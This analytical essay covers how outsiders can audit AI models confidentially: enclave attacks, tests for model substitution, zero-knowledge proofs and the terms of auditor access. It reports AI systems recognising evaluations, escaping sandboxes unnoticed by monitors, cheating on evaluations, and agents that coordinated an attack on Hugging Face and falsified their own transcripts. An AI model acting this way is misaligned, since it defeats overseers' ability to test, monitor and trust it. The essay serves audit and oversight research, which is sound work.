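Asad and Grunseid assumed that the enclave was secure, and the trials did not test this. Enclaves have failed before, and in their account of the 2024 test, Trask and colleagues mentioned several kinds of earlier attack, including some that inferred secrets from a chip's behaviour and others that deliberately caused hardware faults. They thought these attacks had helped enclaves on ordinary processors to mature. The version for AI chips was still in public beta at the time.

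In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a cheap device placed between a server's processor and its memory.

A team led by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed the Battering RAM attack. It broke the confidentiality of SGX, an older Intel enclave technology, by letting attackers read and change protected memory. It also broke attestation on AMD's technology, so a virtual machine with a hidden backdoor could still produce a clean report.

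WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the secret key that an SGX machine uses to sign its attestation reports. TEE.fail, by many of the same researchers, then extended this work to newer servers. It succeeded against Intel's TDX, which protected the processor's memory in the Gemini trial, and against the AMD technology in the 2024 test. With stolen keys, the researchers could also make an AI program appear to be running on a protected Nvidia chip when it was not.

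All three attacks require physical access to a server and control of the software that manages it. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That is a fair description of the products, but it leaves buyers responsible for securing the building where the servers are kept.

Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover the data even if it physically inspected the memory, and that the provider and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees. TEE.fail contradicts both statements, because an operator with the right equipment and some expertise could break the guarantees alone.

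A stolen signing key would also threaten audits on other machines. An attacker who holds the key can sign a false report for software on any computer, so they need to break only one genuine machine, which they could buy. An auditor who checks only the signature's validity would then send their questions to an unprotected computer. To prevent this, the auditor would also need evidence of which chip signed the report and where that chip is.

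#### Who hosts the machine

These attacks matter most when the host is the party the enclave is supposed to keep out. In the Gemini trial, the weights never left Google's cloud, so an enclave failure would have exposed the auditors' prompts to Google but added little risk to the weights. Google gave up little control, so the trial doesn't show that a developer would trust an enclave on someone else's premises with its weights.

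An enclave on the developer's machines is still better than an API, where one careless setting can log the prompts. To get the prompts out of an enclave by these methods, employees would have to install special equipment in a data centre and hide it from their colleagues, risking a scandal if anyone talked. Most companies would not do that to improve a safety score. An intelligence agency protecting questions about nuclear weapons can't rely on that reluctance, and would have good reason to insist on hardware in its own building.

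If the auditor hosts the machine, the developer risks having its model's weights stolen. The attacker might be a foreign state that has broken into the auditor's premises without the auditor knowing. The developer would want locked racks, cameras and vetted staff, which many auditors can't provide.

Using a cloud company with no stake in the audit is a reasonable compromise. Neither the developer nor the auditor would have physical access to the server, and a thief would need help from the cloud company's staff. In the 2024 test, for example, Microsoft's Azure hosted material from Anthropic and the UK institute, although Microsoft and Nvidia also ran the services that checked the attestation. The auditor could run its own attestation check, as Trask and colleagues noted at the time, and the contract could require the cloud company to record every visit to the machine and let both parties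 inspect the records. Developers that run their own clouds, such as Google, would have to send their weights to a competitor's data centre.

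## Evidence on fraud and on proving which model was tested

An enclave can work correctly and still hold the wrong model, because the hash of a generic loader doesn't identify the weights it loads. This would let a developer serve one model under the name of another, which is called model substitution. A developer could also test the right model but publish only the favorable results, or change the bad ones. An auditor could misreport its findings, perhaps to keep a client. An outsider could get an auditor's access with a false identity or a stolen login.

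### Substitution on the open market

The best evidence of model substitution concerns resellers rather than developers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell models such as GPT-5 and Gemini more cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. It found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

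They then tested 24 endpoints (addresses where software can reach a particular model) from three of the services. Eleven gave answers that didn't match the advertised model's usual patterns, and another three deviated substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own API, while the supposedly identical model answered about 37% correctly through the resellers. Safety results were also unreliable. Harmfulness scores were slightly below the official model's in some cases and nearly twice as high in others.

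Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and a large developer has far more to lose than they do from being caught substituting models. A failed match is also evidence of substitution but not proof. Still, the resellers had an obvious motive, since they could save money by running a cheaper model. Many researchers published results without knowing which model had produced them.

Even without fraud, an auditor can test a different model from the one released. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version of the model behind Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version is a cautious way to check for dangerous abilities, but the findings don't automatically apply to the released model.

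### What statistical tests catch

An auditor who can see only text can compare two piles of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, took one pile from the API under suspicion and the other from a copy of the model that they knew was genuine. They asked each to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, ten times per snippet, which gave 250 samples per pile. For two answers to the same prompt, $k$ counts the positions at which both have the same token. The test compares how alike answers are within each pile with how alike they are across the two:

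$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(\text{ref},\text{ref}')] + \mathbb{E}[k(\text{API},\text{API}')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(\text{ref},\text{API})]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs of answers. If the same model produced both sets of answers, the result should be close to zero. To measure how much it differs from zero by chance, Gao and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of sets from the genuine model. They then set the threshold so that an API serving that model would fail 5% of the time.

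The chance of catching a dishonest API provider depends on which model it serves in place of the advertised one. One common substitute is a quantised copy, whose weights are stored with fewer digits so that it costs less to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of test to a provider that uses a quantised copy for only some of its answers. The last row of the table gives the result.

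| What the API serves | Chance that the test catches it |
|---|---|
| An unrelated model | 100% |
| Another size or version of Llama | About 75% |
| A quantised or watermarked copy | 77% (median) |
| A quantised copy for 20% of answers | About 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate |

The test was also poor at detecting very light rounding of the weights. Cai and colleagues found it much less reliable on smaller models, where it detected a full switch to a quantised copy less than 20% of the time.

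Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. It flagged 11 of them. Some were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been. A flag can mean an undisclosed cost saving or a wrongly implemented setting, so it isn't proof of dishonesty. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The team says it shared nothing with any provider before publication.)

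Other methods did worse in Cai and colleagues' comparison. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its quantised copy were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family at best, and a hidden instruction could make it give another name. Quantisation barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. A test that required identical answers would fail honest providers, because small differences in hardware and software change the text even when the model always picks its most likely next word.

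Log-probabilities were the strongest signal, but a provider can stop offering them, and the auditor needs its own copy of the model to compare against.

Newer tests are cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the fact that models asked for a random number, letter or colour produce some answers more often than others. They ask five such questions 50 times each, and the 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. They tested all 240 pairings of 16 current models, with one model substituted for the other. For the four models whose costs they analysed, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. But changing the standing instructions or the text-generation settings can make the test report a substitution when the model is the same, and a dishonest provider could easily recognise the five fixed questions.

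All these tests need a trustworthy sample of the real model. Anyone can download an open model, and a reseller's customer can compare the reseller's answers with the official API's. With an unreleased closed model, the developer is the only source, so the auditor has nothing to compare it with. The auditor can, however, save the model's answers from the audit and compare them with the public service's answers after release. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for detecting changes in an API over time. A mismatch would justify questioning the developer, although a new safety filter could also cause one.

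### How many queries are enough

Suppose a developer sends a random 5% of queries to another model, and the auditor can recognise every answer that comes from it. Each query has a 95% chance of reaching the right model, so the chance that 60 queries expose the switch at least once is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95.$$

If the developer switches models on only 1% of queries, the auditor needs 299 queries for the same 95% chance. Both figures are optimistic, because nobody can reliably recognise a quantised copy from a single answer.

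The calculation also assumes that the auditor is treated like everyone else. If the developer always serves the auditor's account honestly, the auditor's share of switched answers is zero, and the chance of catching the fraud is $1 - 1^{n} = 0$ however large $n$ is. Miao and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both warn that a provider can do this by recognising the test questions, though recognising the account is easier.

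The auditor could instead buy access through several ordinary customer accounts and ask questions that look like normal use. This is only possible after release, because before then there are no ordinary customers for the auditor to blend in with.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can tie itself to one model by publishing a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash of the weights, before the audit starts. The hash doesn't expose the weights, but the developer can't later pass off another file as the one it committed to. An inspector with access to the data centre a year later can hash the file in use and compare the result with the published hash.

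A hash alone doesn't show that the committed file produced any particular answer. It also doesn't indicate whether a change to the model is important or trivial, because rounding the weights and training away the model's refusals both produce a completely different hash.

A zero-knowledge proof can link the file to the answers. It's a cryptographic proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to show that a model with fixed, private weights reaches a stated score on public test questions. The developer runs the model, generates proofs of its outputs, and publishes them with the score. Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

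This would stop a developer from inventing a score, but the developer could still prove its results on twenty tests and publish only the best three. To prevent that, someone has to set the list of tests in advance and require the developer to report every result. The questions in this scheme are also public, so a developer could train the model on them and then produce a valid proof of the inflated score.

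The main objection to this method has been its speed. *NanoZK* (2026), which proposes proving each layer separately, reports that EZKL, the proof toolkit South and colleagues used, ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine beyond a model width of 512. That is narrower than even GPT-2. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) still called such proofs prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

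That judgement is already out of date. *Sable* (November 2026) compares several systems by proving time. The 2024 system zkLLM takes about 30 seconds per billion parameters for every thousand tokens on one chip. A newer system, FlashProve, takes 0.56 seconds on a more recent chip, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. Sable's own method is about as fast on a 32-billion-parameter model, but it isn't yet zero-knowledge, so it wouldn't protect the weights.

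Take a test of 1,000 questions at 1,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. At FlashProve's rate, the proof would take

$$0.56\ \text{s} \times 100 \times 1{,}000 = 56{,}000\ \text{s},$$

or nearly 16 hours on one chip. At zkLLM's rate it would take 35 days. The estimate assumes that the rate holds for larger models and longer texts, which is generous. FlashProve's figure comes from texts of about a thousand tokens, and reasoning models can write far more than that on a single question.

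Without a graphics chip, proving is much slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for 16 tokens on an ordinary processor took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large.

A proof that takes a day is fast enough for an occasional audit but too slow for checking every customer's answer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) makes a similar distinction, recommending zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits and enclaves or spot checks for heavy traffic.

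Spot checks can be very fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to all the intermediate numbers of a computation and the checker examines a few of them. With Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of the same model. But each spot check reveals some activations and weights, so a developer would have to limit how many it answered.

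#### Proving how a model came about

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, extend the idea to training. Their system, ZkAudit, has two stages:

1. The developer publishes hashes of its training data and its finished weights, and proves that honest training on that data produced those weights.
2. An auditor sends a function to compute on the data and weights, for example one that counts how many questions from a public benchmark are in the training set. The developer returns the answer with a proof that it used the committed files.

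ZkAudit reveals only the answer and the model's architecture to the auditor, but leading developers keep their architectures secret. It also doesn't protect against poisoned data. If someone planted examples in the training set to create a backdoor, the proof would correctly confirm that the developer trained on them.

Training is also much harder to prove than a test run, because it lasts for months, each step depends on the previous one, and much of it is random, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the steps it covers for a single 512-token challenge takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds on models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. At the slower rate, one machine would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion training tokens this way, so proofs of training for leading models can be spot checks at most.

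### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves instead of proofs, and they try to follow the model from the test to the customer. Their protocol has three steps:

1. **Prepare.** If the model is too large for the enclave that will run the test, the developer loads it into another enclave, which makes a quantised copy. The hardware signs a statement that links the hashes of the original and the copy.
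2. **Audit.** The developer sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in its encrypted questions and scoring code. The enclave runs the test and releases one aggregated result. A signed statement links that result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and goes into a public log.
3. **Use.** The developer serves customers from an enclave as well. It checks the model's hash against the log and refuses to run if they differ. Each answer comes with signed evidence that it came from the model with the published result.

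The third step lets customers check whether the model they are using is the one that was tested. This addresses the largest gap in the other methods. Neither a zero-knowledge proof of a test score nor a double-blind test like the one Google DeepMind ran shows which model customers get after the test.

The signed result also makes one kind of dishonest audit harder, since an auditor can't change a score that the enclave has already published. An auditor could still write an easy test. In Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, the auditor and a regulator agree on the code and questions beforehand, which helps if the regulator has the expertise to notice that a test is too easy. The signature doesn't cover the auditor's written report, so the auditor could also describe a worrying score as reassuring.

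The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which at the time had no access to graphics chips.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but their prices show that this figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave, and that the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. A million-token test in the enclave would take more than six days and cost $58, compared with 83 minutes and $1.20 on the graphics chip.

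Nearly all of the delay came from the lack of a graphics chip, so these figures are a poor guide to the slowdown on a modern system. When Cai and colleagues ran a similar model in an H100 enclave, throughput fell by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one.

The lower score is a more lasting problem. The enclave ran a quantised copy, which scored 7.5 points lower than the full model, though a shorter context accounts for part of that. In a test of dangerous knowledge, where a low score counts as safe, the copy could pass while the full model that customers use would fail. Chips with more memory make quantising less necessary, but the largest models may still need it.

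The guarantee also covers only customers who are served from an enclave and do the check. The developer could use another version internally, and the signed result doesn't cover tools or standing instructions added after the audit. Every update needs a new audit, or at least a decision about whether the old result still applies. The guarantee also depends on the hardware's signing keys staying secret, and researchers have extracted keys from some enclaves.

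### The same weights behaving differently

Even if the tested and deployed weights are identical, the model may behave differently in use because it can recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

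凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

A model can wonder whether it's being tested and still behave as usual. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, a judge that reviewed signs from inside the model concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody knows how far to discount a good result. A hash or a zero-knowledge proof can't help, because the model tested is the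 model in use.

Monitoring the model after release, as a fallback, is also becoming less reliable. In the institute's least protected simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a model can do), a monitor saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, 45% of the escape attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, and the institute was testing a pre-release version without safeguards, so the result shows what the model can do more than what it is inclined to do.

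### Tighter seals, fewer readers

Somebody therefore has to look at what the model did during a test, but the strongest confidentiality protections prevent this. The Attestable Audits protocol releases only one aggregated result from the enclave, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals only the agreed output to outsiders.

Schnabl and colleagues' model scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, but 57.4% once they excluded answers that the scoring program couldn't read. An outsider with only the signed score couldn't tell whether the model lacked knowledge or formatted its answers badly. A signed score can also hide cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model may seem to complete a difficult task when it has really exploited a flaw in the test, and the enclave would sign that score like any other.

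The double-blind test of Gemini restricted access less tightly. AVERI's graders could read the responses and spot strange answers, but nobody outside AVERI could check their grading. Alternatively, the enclave could release a random sample of transcripts, or a few vetted people from each side could read them all in a secure room, though each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

For a decision about whether to release a dangerous model, an audit with readable transcripts and looser confidentiality seems better than a fully sealed audit that reveals only a score. Score-only audits suit routine checks of small updates, if auditors have already found the test's flaws by running it openly on other models. Transcripts also have limits, because models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems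 that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model.

### Checking who the auditor is

Impostors are a risk to the developer, and the usual defence is an identity check. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access, gives approved security professionals abilities that ordinary accounts don't have. A developer could screen auditors in the same way, though OpenAI's scheme isn't an audit programme.

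Individual applicants need a government ID and must pass a "know your customer" check like those banks use. Since 1 September 2026, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login secret that stays on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without one revert to standard access. Applicants must also describe their professional use. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

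The passkey is the most useful of these measures against a stolen account, because a thief with only the password can't log in. It doesn't help if an intruder takes over the auditor's computer after login, or if an approved person misuses the access. Checks on organisations can also miss individual users. In April 2025, the analyst Litan told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's ID check for companies using its API verified the organisation and not each user. An auditing firm could pass such a check while an unvetted contractor used its account.

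Identity checks also make substitution easier, because a developer that knows which account belongs to the auditor can serve that account a special model. An auditor would do best with both a verified account for deep testing and anonymous accounts for checking which model the public gets. Anonymous accounts aren't available for models that developers offer only to people who have proved their identity.

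## Case reports of outsiders reading confidential evaluation results

In a double-blind test, the auditor needs to see only the model's answers, not its weights. Someone reviewing a developer's unpublished test results, however, has to read the confidential material itself, and an enclave cannot make them forget it. The developer therefore has to restrict the reviewer through contracts, supervised rooms and a say over what the reviewer publishes.

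People outside the audit get only a summary. They can't repeat the work, so to rely on the summary they have to trust that the auditor saw the important evidence and that the developer didn't remove embarrassing findings afterwards.

### Ways to let someone read a secret

The simplest tool is redaction. A developer can black out passages before an auditor reads a document, or only in the public version. Letting the auditor read everything is far better, because the auditor can then tell the public whether the hidden passages matter. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators should get the full audit report, while the public gets a summarised or redacted version.

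Other tools control where outsiders read confidential material. Companies that are up for sale often let bidders read their files in a data room, a supervised office or a website that records what each visitor opens and prevents copying. A developer can get similar control over a longer review by issuing a laptop, limiting what it can connect to, and taking it back at the end.

A developer can also limit how many people read confidential material. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this with clean teams, an idea borrowed from company mergers. They also suggest that only part of an audit team should see the most sensitive material, on-site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. However, fewer colleagues can then challenge what those readers conclude. Brundage and colleagues add that an AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share with anyone.

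Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. These levels measure how much confidence an audit justifies, and are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what the auditor can reach. At AAL-1, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues set this as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

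### Reviews by document, chat and call

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before or shortly after publication. The first of these reports, from 2025, argued that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft on 20 August, along with a critique by one of its internal teams, sample data from its alignment tests and internal evidence about the model's abilities. The two sides talked in a shared Slack channel and on calls.

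METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. METR can't publish the answers. To check them, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistency, though one interview is weak evidence.

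Anthropic first told METR that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure is worrying because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning while still acting on them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic seems to have believed its first answer, so an auditor who accepted it would have repeated the mistake. METR couldn't directly verify some other answers, including Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for the new model.

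METR asked more than two dozen questions for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic privately disclosed that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a side task unnoticed, had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also said that an automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks, though staff then did a basic check by hand.

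METR published those details but not everything that changed its mind. For instance, it had objected that Anthropic hadn't analysed why the new model refused less often to help with safety research. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause in private, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment that the explanation was good.

METR also assessed Anthropic's five redactions in the report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that publishing any of the passages would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to public understanding, although part of one could have been published with little downside. It also corrected Anthropic's labeling, noting that one passage marked as intellectual property contained none but was commercially sensitive.

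This check doesn't cover material that a developer leaves out altogether instead of redacting. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reviews a part of Anthropic's February 2026 report that had no redactions for METR to judge but relied heavily on non-public evidence, including an internal staff survey. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work and didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

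METR agreed with the main conclusions of both sabotage reports, but METR (2026) found that the automated research section didn't adequately support its conclusion. It also found that the staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were instances of an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning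 and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and methods.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they hid anything or collaborated, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. They excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

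OpenAI gave the outside reviewers about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and the reviewers spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request datasets, and their conclusions were limited by what OpenAI sent.

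| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 280 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

OpenAI had planned only one visit, after which the team wrote that it couldn't draw confident conclusions. The team didn't learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, recording different commands from the ones the machine ran. At least 96 transcripts contained such falsifications, all apparently small-scale testing. A report based on the two days OpenAI first offered would have missed them. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing more visits, but an auditor with a fixed contract might not get a third.

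Wijk and colleagues checked the final set for gaps in a way that other auditors could copy. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for 99. If the transcripts had covered the authors of only 95% of messages, the chance of finding at least 99 would have been

$$0.95^{100} + 100\times 0.05\times 0.95^{99} \approx 0.04.$$

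The sample therefore supports their estimate that the agents in the set sent more than 95% of the messages. The share of activity is lower because many transcripts were missing pieces. The method works only when the auditor has a second record to compare against, such as the message board, and can trust that record too.

Nobody could have read all this. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average was 2 million and a person reads 400 tokens a minute, one reading would take

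$$\frac{1{,}300\times 2{,}000{,}000}{400} = 6.5\ \text{million minutes},$$

or about 54 years of full-time work. At the highest speed that OpenAI allowed, AI agents could process the same text in under seven minutes. The team handed most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and read selected passages itself.

The team worked with the data on-site but finished the report elsewhere, without access to it. By then it had lost track of which agent produced one piece of reasoning quoted in the report, and it couldn't check whether another agent had really gone through with an experiment on its own task. With a secure connection from their own offices, the researchers could have checked both.

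Meanwhile, METR and Redwood each had a researcher at OpenAI for a different pilot, which tested the system that monitors the company's internal agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on-site, and the devices OpenAI issued never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affect its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified this.

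### Auditors who stay

Visits of a few days suit a single incident, but an auditor has to stay longer to judge how a company handles risk from month to month. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had become embedded auditors, with access to its internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They have office space and, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, laptops issued by Anthropic. The company has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The auditors cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

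Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a three-tier system for outside auditors. First-tier auditors carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier auditors get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR, the only organisation in the third tier, also has employee-like access, on similar publication terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working towards an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, for model evaluations and adversarial testing.

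OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" for outsiders in September. The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November, which it also presented as part of its commitments under a White House accord, are narrower. The auditors' tasks and access, as set out in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), differ a great deal:

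| Auditor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and certain staff |
| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Agreed access", with a narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
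| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Analysing the inside of models during training, to find and fix faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Goodfire seems to be acting more as a specialist contractor than as an auditor. It will publish findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

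Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and write two reports. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

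Developers seem willing to let outsiders read a great deal if the outsiders work on site. Very little of the deepest reading in these cases was remote. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports through shared documents, messages and calls, which a reviewer could have done from anywhere, but Anthropic chose and prepared most of the evidence for those reviews. When researchers read large amounts of raw internal material at OpenAI, they did it on its premises. The METR team at Anthropic has desks there and works on Anthropic's machines.

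### Who decides what the public learns

Access does little for the public if the developer can suppress the findings. The terms have varied widely, even for the same auditor within one year.

| Engagement | What the developer could do | What the auditor could say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | Whether any redactions had happened |
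| Test of OpenAI's agent monitoring, July–August 2026 | Receive the full 61-page report and redact the public summary | Nothing about specific redactions |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work | Whether it had removed anything important without an agreed description |
| Anthropic's first tier | Refuse permission to publish | – |
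| Anthropic's second and third tiers | Require redactions, for METR within narrowly defined categories | Its objections to them, without revealing the hidden information |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

Anthropic did not use its veto in March. METR reworded one minor criticism that revealed too much about how the model's training had changed, and disclosed the change. But a veto can influence a review even if nobody uses it, because the reviewer knows about it while writing. METR said at the time that it wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions, and the terms Anthropic announced in October include that limit.

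For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence about the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version, but METR says they had no editorial control. This arrangement lets a developer keep evidence confidential without controlling the conclusions, although a conclusion may look weak if its best evidence is withheld.

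That can also happen under Apollo's terms. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them as allowing OpenAI to redact the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells the team that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't access the logs, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers still wouldn't know about the monitor.

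The terms were in dispute until shortly before Anthropic's announcement. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. One person familiar with past dealings said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. For example, a model's architecture affects how much reasoning it can do without writing it down. Another source said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. The day before Anthropic published its terms, METR had called for private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

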